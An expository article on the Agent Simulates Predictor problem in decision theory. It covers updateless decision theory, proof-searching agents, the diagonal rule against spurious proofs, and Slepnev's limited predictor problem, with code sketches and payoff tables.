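# Vladimir Slepnev's proof-based approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem

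## The puzzle Gary Drescher posed in 2010

The Agent Simulates Predictor problem, or ASP, is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a decision-maker with a lot of computing power ends up poorer than a weaker one would. Gary Drescher, author of the 2006 book *Good and Real*, posed it informally in April 2010 as a difficulty for updateless decision theory, which was then less than a year old. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes online as cousin_it, stated it precisely as a problem about programs that search for proofs. In 2012 he devised an easier related problem, the limited predictor problem, which such programs can win.

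### Newcomb's problem and the updateless answer

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
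|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses. Yet if the predictor is reliable, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) say that game theory appears to give two conflicting recommendations here, and they trace the conflict to different assumptions about how the choice is related to the prediction.

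Causal decision theory, the academic standard, recommends two-boxing because nothing the agent does now can cause a change in the box. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show what is odd about this reasoning with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the probability that its twin cooperates as a fixed number p. It calculates an expected payoff of 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The twin does the same, and both get 1. But p can't stay fixed when the reasoner's choice changes, because identical programs return identical outputs.

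Updateless decision theory (UDT) starts from that logical link. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines the decision-maker as a program S that must pick an output, given its own source code and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. Dai asks what follows, as a matter of computation, if S returns Y rather than Z on input X. Any program that calls S with input X will then receive Y, and so will any program that calls a differently written subroutine with the same outputs as S. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent is one such program, so the agent's choice of output also determines what the copy returns to the predictor, and the agent therefore one-boxes.

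The name refers to a step that the theory leaves out. A UDT agent does not first use its observations to rule out possible worlds and then choose within what remains. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the idea as a formula, following a revision that Dai made in 2010. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · V(E),

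where the sum runs over possible outcomes E, V(E) is the value of an outcome to the agent, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E on the supposition that it implements f. It finds the mapping with the highest total, and only afterwards looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it has actually received.

All of the difficulty is in M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Dai assumed that the agent had one and listed how it should work as an open problem.

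### Agents that search for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced the intuition with formal proof. The world is a program U that returns a payoff. The agent is a program A, which U calls. Both are deterministic, and A can read the source code of both. With 1 standing for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem comes out roughly like this:

```
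def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # prediction: run A
    if A() == 1:                           # A's actual choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length in a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that is strong enough to reason about programs. It looks for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". When the search ends, it returns the action a from the theorem with the largest payoff u.

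Here the agent can easily prove the two theorems that matter without examining its own code. If A() is 1, U fills the opaque box and returns $1,000,000. If A() is 2, U leaves it empty and returns $1,000. The $1,001,000 outcome in the table never occurs, because the prediction would have to differ from the choice, and both are calls to the same program. So the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

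It is a little surprising that this works. A is deterministic and in fact returns 1, so "A()=2" is false, and a false statement implies anything. "A()=2 implies U()=10,000,000" is therefore true, and the agent would take both boxes if it found a proof of it. The agent finds no such proof as long as PA proves only truths, because if it did, A would return 2 and U would return $1,000, making the proved statement false. Under the same condition, the theorem the agent acts on must give the correct payoff, since acting on it makes its premise true.

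### Spurious proofs and the diagonal rule

That argument deals with proofs that assign a bad action a high payoff, but proofs that assign a good action a low payoff need more care. An agent that stops searching as soon as it has one payoff for each action may find a spurious proof. Such a proof is valid, but its conclusion that an action has a bad payoff holds only because the agent does not take that action.

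Benson-Tilsen (2014) works through the usual example in *UDT with Known Search Order*. An agent chooses between an action that pays 5 and one that pays 10. Suppose PA can prove that, if a proof of "taking the 10 pays 0" exists, the agent will find it before the proof of "taking the 10 pays 10". If PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then PA also proves that it does not take the 10, and from this it follows that taking the 10 pays 0, or any other amount. The agent finds the proof that taking the 10 pays 0, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5. So PA can prove the conditional "if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5". By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves a conditional of this form, it also proves the conclusion. The agent therefore takes the 5, even though every step in the reasoning is valid.

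Vladimir Nesov, who worked with Slepnev on these models, proposed a fix that Slepnev (2011) built into the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves "A()≠a" for some action a, and if so, it immediately takes a. This is called the diagonal rule, or playing chicken with the universe. If PA is sound, the rule never fires, because a proof that the agent will avoid an action would make the agent take it, and the proof would be wrong. PA therefore has no such proof from which to derive spurious claims about payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a proof that one-boxing pays $42 would combine with the genuine proof that it pays $1,000,000 to show that the agent does not one-box. The diagonal rule would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

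Slepnev's 2011 agent is somewhat idealized because it consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a statement has a proof. The oracle let him drop the maximum proof length, which he disliked as a "magic constant" that nothing in the world program determines. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, a strategy equivalent to the diagonal rule is the only one that guarantees the best available outcome. He is still unhappy with the rule because the agent seems to deliberately undermine its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

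### Drescher's argument

In the cases above, the predictor was at least as capable as the agent, because it ran the agent's code. Drescher made the agent more capable than the predictor. His predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail and relies instead on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

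The agent simulates the predictor and learns the prediction, so it assigns that prediction probability 1. The probability stays at 1 whatever else the agent conditions on, including its own action, so the agent does not regard the prediction as depending on its choice. If the opaque box contains an amount m, one-boxing pays m and two-boxing pays m + $1,000, whether m is a million dollars or zero. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

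The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anyone. It knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate it, and the previous paragraph's conclusion does not depend on the value of m. It therefore deduces that the agent will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation then correctly shows that the predictor predicted two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes and collects $1,000.

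No one in this story has a false belief, which makes the result hard to dismiss as a trick. In terms of proofs, only the line of U that fills the opaque box differs from the ordinary case. That line now runs a separate calculation instead of calling A, and the agent can run the same calculation. It can then prove that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000, whereas in the ordinary case it could prove $1,000,000 and $1,000. The diagonal rule does not exclude the new proofs, because the agent gets them by running the predictor, not from a proof about which action it will avoid. Soares and Fallenstein mention a related weakness of proof search, which is that the agent can pick the best action only if a proof of its good outcome exists, and there may well be no such proof when other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will prescribe.

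This outcome would be unsurprising for causal decision theory, which also two-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. UDT was supposed to do better, since it tells an agent to choose the output that makes things go best. Yet an agent using any decision theory that one-boxes here would end up $999,000 richer, provided the predictor can deduce that it one-boxes. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might be one example.

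The problem arises in M, because a UDT agent does not update on what it observes but can still update on what it calculates. Once it has finished simulating the predictor, M(f, E) puts all its weight on outcomes with an empty box, for every mapping f, including those that one-box. This is also why UDT does not take only the opaque box when it knows the box is empty, although it honors other bargains whose benefit lies in a possibility that did not come about. To do so, it would have to find that its one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing, and after the simulation it finds no such connection.

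### Where the difficulty came from

Drescher described the difficulty as the same sort of challenge that UDT already faced in some situations with several agents. Dai had raised one of these in August 2009, in which two similar agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, one moving after the other. If the second player only sees the first player's move, UDT still works, because the second player does not update on the observation and the correlation between the two survives. But if the second player has enough computing power to work out the first player's move, it is no longer uncertain about that move and the correlation disappears. The second player then defects, and the first player, who can foresee this, defects too.

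Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory is closely related to UDT, did not accept that such outcomes were inevitable. He argued that rational agents should never regret having more computing power, because they can always use less of it. Dai objected that the other party may have no way to trust that they will. The same objection applies to ASP, where refraining from simulating the predictor doesn't help the agent unless the predictor, with its limited computing power, can work out in advance that the agent will refrain.

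A bargaining game shows the same pattern more simply. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes a version that Soares and Fallenstein took from Slepnev, in which a human plays a UDT agent able to simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever the human writes, and so writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1. Several commenters thought the proper comparison was Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. The human wins by being easy to simulate, much as a driver wins at Chicken by visibly throwing out the steering wheel.

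When Slepnev put ASP on a list of open problems in November 2010, one response was that it is not a problem for UDT. If the prediction does not depend on the agent's decision, the predictor might as well be a rock, and an agent that finds an empty box placed there by a rock should take the extra $1,000. The opposing view is that the predictor, unlike a rock, reasons about the agent and would have filled the box for one of a different design. Both statements are true, and the disagreement is over whether what would have happened with a different design should count for an agent that already has this one. It does not count under UDT as Dai formulated it, but that can hardly settle the matter, because UDT's notion of dependence is what is in dispute.

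Another reader of the list asked why the agent could not just decide not to predict the predictor. Slepnev answered that the challenge was to find a general theory that would handle this case without special instructions. The formal versions of UDT at the time could not represent a decision to stop thinking.

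## Slepnev's formal model of 2011 and why the stronger agent loses

Drescher's predictor relies on a "high-level understanding" of the agent, which nobody had defined precisely in 2010. Slepnev defined it in a model he posted on the forum LessWrong on May 19, 2011, about a month after working it out. In his version, both players are programs that search for proofs. They differ in the maximum length of the proofs they can find and in the axioms they may use.

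### Two searches of different lengths

The agent A works like the one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It generates every proof up to length M and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor P generates every proof up to a much smaller length N. If P finds a proof of what A will do, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. P also has an axiom that A lacks, which states that A's proof system is consistent.

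```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0    # P searches proofs up to length N
    if A() == 1:                           # A searches proofs up to length M
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

A can simulate P in full, but P comes nowhere near being able to simulate A. P can still work out what A will do, by the following argument:

1. P is a finite calculation, and M is large enough for a complete record of it. A will therefore find a proof that the opaque box holds some definite amount X.
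2. A will then also find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. Suppose A one-boxes anyway. A takes the action with the highest proved payoff, so it must also have found a proof that one-boxing pays some amount Y, where Y is at least X + $1,000.
4. If A really does one-box, a complete record of A's own run is a proof that it does.
5. Combining that record with the two claims about one-boxing gives a proof that U returns X and a proof that U returns Y. A's proof system is then inconsistent.
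6. The consistency axiom rules this out, so A two-boxes.

P finds this proof and leaves the opaque box empty, which makes X zero. A correctly proves that one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it two-boxes and gets $1,000.

The record in step 4 is far longer than M, so A never finds it, but the argument still holds because the consistency axiom covers proofs of every length. P has to fit the whole argument into N symbols. It can do so because the argument requires only a description of M, not a count up to it, and even an enormous number can have a short description, such as 10 to the power of a million. N must be big enough for a fairly short piece of reasoning, while M must be big enough for a record of P checking every possible proof of length N, and the number of those proofs grows exponentially with N.

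P can reason about an agent that is simulating P without getting caught in a loop. It can reach step 6 without first determining X, because the steps hold whether the box is full or empty. This resolves the objection of one reader, who thought the problem contradicted itself because the predictor is supposed to foresee the agent's choice and yet behave the same way whatever the agent chooses.

The argument doesn't carry over to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Another reader expected that it would, since a predictor there could presumably use it as well, and the proof-searching agent would then two-box. But it fails at step 1, because the ordinary predictor runs A and a record of A's run doesn't fit within M, so A can't establish what the box contains before it chooses.

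There was also some hope that Slepnev's agent might solve the problem as it stood, by finding a short and heavily self-referential proof that one-boxing pays a million. Steps 3 to 5 rule this out. With the box empty, any such proof that A could find would make A one-box, and A's proof system would then be inconsistent.

### Why the predictor needs an extra axiom

Slepnev called the consistency axiom an "epistemic advantage", and one reader objected that it was unfair. P needs it because, if P and A used exactly the same axioms and those axioms were sound, P couldn't prove anything about A's choice. Suppose P found a proof that A two-boxes. M is much larger than N, so A would find that proof too. From the statement that it does not one-box, A could derive in a few more lines that one-boxing pays a billion dollars, since a false premise implies anything. A would then one-box, and P would have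 proved something false. In the same way, a proof that A one-boxes would lead A to two-box.

With the extra axiom, P can prove that A two-boxes. A can still simulate P and see that P has found this proof, but the proof relies on an assumption that A's system lacks. A therefore can't infer "I two-box" from "P has proved that I two-box", so it never gets the false premise from which it could derive a billion dollars.

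Giving A a matching axiom about P's consistency does not work either, as the same reader pointed out, because both systems would then be inconsistent. Suppose two systems, S and T, each prove that the other is consistent. If S contained a contradiction, T could verify it, and since T also proves that S is consistent, T would contain a contradiction as well. S can carry out this reasoning, and it also proves that T has no contradiction, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can do that, so S is inconsistent, and the same argument applies to T.

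The model also left open what P should do when it finds no proof either way. The suggestion in the discussion was to leave the opaque box empty. A later reader proposed making this the rule, so that P looks only for a proof of one-boxing and fills the box if and only if it finds one. FairBot, a program for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, similarly cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The agent still two-boxes under this rule, since it can simulate P and gain an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

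This version doesn't need the consistency axiom, but its result is weaker. Without the axiom, P treats the agent as a two-boxer only because it fails to prove otherwise, which isn't a prediction. If P filled the box by default, the same agent would get $1,001,000. The axiom gives P a reason for its correct prediction, as Drescher's story requires.

### Ignoring a proof that is too long

A reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some limit leads to only $1,000. He suggested that each proof could take its own length as a premise, so the payoff from acting on a proof would depend on its length. The agent and predictor could then both show that proofs over the limit lead to $1,000 or nothing, and the agent would choose a shorter one that leads to $1,000,000. He wasn't sure this was correct.

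Another participant answered that the agent could prove such a thing but could not act on it. The damage comes from using the long proof, not from generating it. An agent that simulated the predictor and then disregarded the result would do well, provided that the predictor could prove that the agent would disregard it. Slepnev's agent has no way to disregard a result, because it acts only on theorems that link an action to a payoff, and a theorem about which theorems to use does not do this.

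Slepnev agreed that his formalization could not do this, but he wanted a theory that could. He also mentioned that Dai had a tentative new theory that solved the problem, though he did not describe it. Slepnev's agents did not take their running time into account until the following year, and that was on an easier problem.

### The number game

Slepnev's bargaining game, in which the human writes 9 and the UDT agent settles for 1, has the same structure but no boxes. Soares and Fallenstein use it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) to show that proof-based UDT can pick the wrong option even when it can find a proof about every option.

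Suppose the agent simulates the human and learns that she writes h. It can then prove that writing n pays n dollars if n is at most 10 − h and nothing otherwise, so its best reply is 10 − h. A human who understands this can choose the split by choosing h. She should write 9, because if she wrote 10 the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so she could not count on it to write 0.

The human here plays the part of Slepnev's predictor. She can't simulate the agent, but she has a correct general idea of how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein say that this seems to give her an "epistemic high ground" or a first-mover advantage. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* saw little to explain, since the same thing happens if one player shows her number and leaves the room before the other writes anything. The outcome is the same, but in the number game nobody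 shows a number or leaves, and the human has the first-mover advantage only because the agent can predict her number.

The agent can suffer from this even if it is an imperfect predictor. In the same discussion, Gram_Stone describes a smaller game, with numbers from 0 to 3 and a maximum sum of 3, in which the sensible choices are 1 and 2. Writing 1 guarantees the human $1. Writing 2 gets her $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent wrongly expects a 1 and writes 2. If the agent is right with probability p, writing 2 earns her an average of 2p dollars, so she should do it whenever p is above one half. As a result, a worse predictor can earn more. A perfect predictor gets $1, while an agent that is right slightly less than half the time averages about $1.50, because the human writes 1.

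The number game differs from ASP in that the human gains what the agent gives up, so an agent that learned to hold out for more would be taking it from someone who also has reasons to hold out. In ASP the predictor has no stake in the result, and nobody gets the $999,000 that the agent misses. ASP is therefore the cleaner test of a decision theory, because a better agent could collect the money without anyone else losing anything.

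### Exchanging axioms and computing power

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, who writes as orthonormal, set out a pair of cases that separate a successful agent from an unsuccessful one, using two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. One player has ZFC but can search only proofs up to length N, while the other has only PA but can search proofs of any length, an idealization that requires something like a halting oracle.

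| Case | Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to N | PA, any length | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, any length | ZFC, proofs up to N | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

In both cases the agent goes through the possible payoffs from $1,001,000 down to $0. For each payoff it looks for a proof that one of its actions yields that amount, and it takes the action from the first such proof it finds.

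Both results use a lemma about programs that provably stop within a fixed number of steps. If A is such a program, ZFC has a short proof that A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that A returns 1. One direction holds because ZFC can prove that all of PA's theorems are true. For the other, if A returns 1, writing out its run step by step gives a PA proof that it does. That proof can be very long, since recording a machine's memory at each of N steps may take on the order of N² symbols or more, but only the player with no length limit has to find it.

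In the first case the agent can't carry out the predictor's search, but it can use the lemma. If the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does, so the predictor finds the proof and fills the box. The agent therefore has a short ZFC proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It can't find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would two-box, and the predictor would prove this by tracing the agent's run and leave the box empty, so ZFC would have proved something false. The agent therefore one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

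In the second case the lemma applies to the predictor's short search, which the agent can now reproduce in PA. If the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, the highest payoff on its list, and takes both boxes. If the predictor expects two-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both boxes. All of this has a short proof in ZFC, including that PA yields no false proof of a better payoff. The predictor therefore proves that the agent two-boxes, and it leaves the opaque box empty. This is Slepnev's result again, with ZFC's proof that PA is sound in place of his consistency axiom.

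The winning agent can prove that the prediction will be right without being able to calculate it. The losing agent can calculate the prediction but has no proof that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, because PA can't prove even its own consistency, let alone ZFC's.

Stronger axioms alone would not be enough for the losing agent to win, and LaVictoire's version swaps the agent's and predictor's computing power as well as their axioms. For example, an agent with ZFC and a very long search still loses to a predictor that has PA and a short search, and that leaves the box empty unless it can prove that the agent one-boxes. The agent's axioms are stronger, and it can prove that PA is sound. But it can also simulate the predictor, so it learns what is in the box and takes both boxes. Since PA is sound, the predictor never proves that the agent one-boxes, and the agent gets $1,000. LaVictoire's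 agent wins partly because its search is too short for it to find the prediction.

A follow-up, *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits its original idea to Jessica Taylor, describes the same tradeoff between stronger axioms and greater deductive power at other levels of idealization. A finite version is closer to real programs, while versions with oracles are easier to prove things about. When the agent has the greater deductive power, the predictor proves that the agent will two-box whichever prediction is made, and again leaves the box empty.

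### Does the prediction depend on the agent?

The objection that two-boxing is correct because the predictor might as well be a rock also applies to the formal model, since P never calls A. Drescher replied that the meaning of "depend" is exactly what is in dispute. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box don't depend causally on the choice either, so anyone who one-boxes there has already accepted that some other kind of dependence matters.

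Slepnev's agent judges what depends on its actions by what it can prove about their consequences, and a discussion of LaVictoire's cases showed why this is awkward. One commenter accepted that two-boxing might be right in both formal models of ASP, since the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. But he was still worried that the agent proves "if I one-box, I get $0" and does not prove "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". Both statements are true simply because the agent does not one-box. He would have been less troubled if the agent had proved both or neither. Instead, the agent treats only the first as information about what one-boxing would bring, because it follows from a calculation the agent was able to finish.

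A later suggestion was to require a short proof that if the agent takes an action, the limited predictor predicts that action. The agent would then count the prediction as a consequence of its choice. Such proofs are not automatically available, because the agent would have to reason in a way that the predictor can follow, and the predictor cannot follow a long simulation.

Other critics objected to the problem itself. One distinguished a strategy, which maps observations to decisions, from a decision theory, which produces a strategy from a description of the world. This critic argued that the predictor is part of the world and may examine only the strategy, and that the problem is ill-posed if the predictor examines how the agent arrived at it. Another reader agreed that the agent's final decision alone no longer determines the outcome, because the predictor can follow high-level reasoning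 but not a simulation of the predictor. This reader put ASP in a different class from Newcomb's problem, but not quite in the same class as a game that rewards players for choosing options alphabetically.

ASP differs from the alphabetical game, which rewards an agent for its method of choosing. The predictor in ASP tries to determine only which boxes the agent will take, and it examines the agent's method because it is too weak to find out any other way. The objection about strategies still has some force, because two agents that both one-box can receive different amounts in ASP if the predictor can prove this about only one of them. A theory that evaluates only final choices cannot represent that difference.

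One reader's solution was to one-box even while expecting the box to be empty. If the agent's program plainly does this whatever its simulation shows, the predictor can prove it and will fill the box, so the box is never empty. But Slepnev's agent would never arrive at this behavior by comparing proved payoffs, because its simulation would now show a full box and it would have a valid proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000.

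## The limited predictor problem of 2012

In March 2012 Slepnev posted an easier problem, the limited predictor problem (LPP), in which the agent's earnings depend on how long it takes to decide. He gave Dai much of the credit for the ideas. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and checks its output, rather than proving theorems about the agent. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that it will two-box.

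```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if run(A, N) == 1 else 0    # run A for N steps; unfinished counts as 2
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that thinks for long enough can simulate this predictor too, but by then it will have used more than N steps, so it can only find that the box is empty. The best it can then do is two-box for $1,000.

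The LPP predictor runs the agent's program for up to N steps, while an ASP predictor can prove things about the program without running it. If a program counts to 10^100 and then returns 1, an ASP predictor can read the code, prove in a few lines that the program one-boxes, and fill the box. The LPP predictor stops after N steps and leaves the box empty, so the program gets nothing. LPP is easier to analyze because the only thing the agent has to establish about the predictor is that the agent itself will finish in time.

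Slepnev wanted a single program that reads the source code of the world and also handles similar problems, such as one where actions 1 and 2 have swapped meanings. He therefore didn't count a program that always returns 1 as a solution, even though it wins whenever N is large enough to run it. He was willing to assume that N is above some minimum, since any agent needs time to read the problem. At first he expected to find a program that would win for every N above that minimum.

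### With a halting oracle

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* already solves LPP. It uses the oracle first to apply the diagonal rule and then to find a provable payoff for each action. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up.

With two actions and four possible payoffs, this agent asks the oracle at most ten questions: two for the diagonal rule and eight about payoffs. Each answer takes one step, however long the proof behind it. The code guarantees the limit of ten questions whatever the oracle answers, so PA can easily prove that the agent finishes within, say, 1,000 steps. If N is larger than that, PA can also prove that the predictor's run will finish and return the agent's real choice. The problem then reduces to the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and the agent one-boxes.

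The predictor must be able to run the agent's oracle calls, so it has an oracle too. This makes it a strange weak predictor, because within N steps it can get answers that no ordinary computer could. The oracle also removes the computing time that reasoning would otherwise take, and that time is most of the difficulty in ASP.

### When N is a random number

Without an oracle, the agent has to look for proofs itself, and Slepnev found that it usually can't do this in time. Suppose N is an algorithmically random number near 10^12, meaning that the shortest way to specify it is to write it out, which takes about 40 bits. The predictor's code has to contain N, and any proof about the world program has to quote that code, so the proof is more than 40 bits long. An agent that tries every possible proof in order of length must go through at least 2^40 candidates, or about 1.1 × 10^12, before it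 reaches one that could be relevant, and by then it has used up its N steps.

In practice the search would miss the deadline by far more, because the proof also has to contain the rest of the world program and some reasoning, and every additional bit doubles the search. Another 100 bits would multiply it by about 10^30. A longer deadline doesn't help either, because doubling N adds a bit to the proof, which also doubles the search.

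Most numbers are close to random in this sense. There are about 2^30 descriptions shorter than 30 bits, so they can describe fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 2^40. Slepnev therefore concluded that exhaustive search fails on most LPPs.

The proof is not hard to find for anyone who understands the problem, but searching for it by trying every string of symbols takes too long. An agent that could construct the proof directly would have more than enough time. Slepnev's models included no theory of how to do that, however, and proving anything about their behavior depended on the exhaustive search.

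One reader offered N = 3^^^3 as a counterexample. This notation uses five characters to describe a number far too large to write out. The argument fails for such an N because the proof can be short while the deadline is enormous.

### An agent that reasons about its own running time

Slepnev's third result is a program that wins in cases like this one. He adapted it from an earlier agent that searched through longer and longer proofs without a fixed limit. The new one works as follows:

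1. For L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, search all proofs up to length L for statements of the form "if A()=a and runtime(A) < g(L), then U()=u". Stop after finding at least one for every action a.
2. Search all proofs up to length f(L) for a statement of the form "if runtime(A) < g(L), then A()≠a". If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Here runtime(A) is the total number of steps the agent takes, and f is some fast-growing function, such as f(L) = 10^L. The function g(L) is an upper bound on runtime(A) if step 1 stops at length L. The programmer can work out g in advance by calculating how long it takes to check every proof up to a given length.

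The "intended" proof is the one a person would give. If the agent finishes in fewer than g(L) steps, and g(L) is less than N, then the predictor's run of the agent also finishes and returns the same answer. One-boxing therefore pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. When the agent's search reaches the length of this proof, it has a payoff for each action, and it one-boxes. It has also stopped within g(L) steps, so the proof's assumptions about the action and the running time are both true.

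Step 2 is the diagonal rule with a time limit, and it protects the agent from spurious proofs. Suppose step 1 stopped at some shorter length K because it found a spurious proof that one-boxing pays $0. Combined with the intended proof, the spurious proof would show that the agent doesn't one-box if it finishes within g(K) steps. The combined proof is only a little longer than its two parts together, so it fits within f(K) unless the intended proof is vastly longer than the spurious one. Step 2 would then find the combined proof and make the agent one-box within g(K) steps. This would contradict what was proved, which is impossible if PA is sound.

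This protection takes a lot of computation. If the intended proof is 1,000 bits long, step 2 must check all proofs of up to 10^1000 bits, and there are about 2^(10^1000) such proofs. So g(L) grows as a double exponential, and N must be even larger but still short to write down.

Writing N as 10^k, for some ordinary number k, is never enough for the agent to win. If k has d digits, N is at most 10^(10^d), and the proof has to include all d digits, at more than three bits each, so g(L) is larger than 2^(10^(3d)), which is always more than N. But if N is 10^(10^k), the agent wins as soon as k is somewhat larger than the length of the proof in bits. In the example, k = 10,000 would be enough. Since k is exponential in its number of digits, this N is a triple exponential of the length of its description. Slepnev's condition was that the predictor's code define N with triple exponentials or some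 more compact notation.

No physical computer could finish running this agent, and nobody will ever face a predictor that allows that much running time. The result proves that an agent without an oracle can take its own running time into account and still choose by comparing the payoffs it has proved.

A reader asked whether the agent had to mention its running time, since any proof of "if A()=a, then U()=u" would have to establish the same time limit anyway. Slepnev was not sure at first, and wondered whether the agent would find such a proof. The agent would have to prove that its own search will succeed before the deadline, and a statement can have a short proof even when there is no short proof that the agent will find it. The reader later agreed that the version without running time had no obviously short proof. Slepnev's agent avoids the problem by assuming that it will finish in time,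 which it does.

### Choosing when to stop

Slepnev thought the method had uses beyond LPP. He described UDT and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory as designed for problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's decision. But a program could also work out how the payoff depends on both its output and its running time, and then choose both. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ambient decision theory*, its name for versions of UDT based on first-order logic, describes an agent as controlling which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. A program's definition also fixes the number of steps it takes, so an agent can control that number in the same sense.

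To do this, the program needs its own source code and a correct count of the steps it has used. It can get the source code by quining, a standard technique that lets a program contain a description of itself. A clever enough program could then decide to waste time, or to stop after an even number of steps if the world rewarded that. Slepnev thought the same approach would also work for memory use and other properties of programs.

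Slepnev's agent is less versatile. It only proves things about finishing before a certain limit, so it needs a problem where finishing early does no harm. Slepnev called these "LPP-like problems", in which the payoff depends only on the agent's answer and its running time, and returning the same answer sooner never makes the agent worse off. His agent also does well on the ordinary Newcomb's problem, which belongs to this class because running time makes no difference there. A game that pays only agents that stop after exactly a million steps falls outside the class.

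ASP is also outside the class. The program that counts to 10^100 earns $1,000,000 from the ASP predictor. Another program could take just as long to give the same answer but earn nothing, because its code is too complicated for the predictor to prove anything about.

### Whether such problems are fair

The obvious objection to rewarding an agent according to how it computes is that no program can then do well everywhere. If the world can inspect the agent's code or count its steps, then for any program there is a world that penalizes that program in particular. Slepnev had accepted a form of this objection in 2010, in a discussion of his first proof-searching agent, when he said that the agent was optimal only if the world depended on nothing except its return value.

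LPP is unfair by that standard, because its outcome depends on how many steps the agent takes. Yet Slepnev's agent wins some versions of it without doing worse in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. No agent can do well in every world, but that doesn't mean all problems that depend on running time have to be ruled out.

ASP is harder to classify as fair or unfair. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* called a problem fair if it is easy to prove what each action leads to, and listed ASP as slightly unfair, along with versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are not in identical positions. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, counts Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's decision, not to how the agent reached it. In 2019 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether ASP is fair in this sense,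 given that its predictor can only predict agents with simple enough algorithms.

Dai answered that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem, and that ASP captures something about bargaining, with the number game as his example. (Soares and Fallenstein credit that game to Slepnev, but Dai couldn't find it in the post they cite and believed he had come up with it himself.) He saw little point in defining a class of fair problems that excludes ASP when ASP might well be solvable. He thought his own idea, UDT2, did better on ASP, though it was less elegant than he had hoped.

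Leong suspected that any theory that did well on ASP would do badly on something else. Dai disagreed. He argued that if one theory handles problems like ASP and another handles the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. This combination would be a decision theory that does well on both kinds of problem.

Dai's argument is a good answer to the claim that there must be a tradeoff, but it assumes that sorting the problems takes no computation. In LPP, the sorting uses up steps before the deadline. In ASP, the predictor has to follow the sorting as well as the decision, and if it can't, the agent gains nothing by choosing the right theory.

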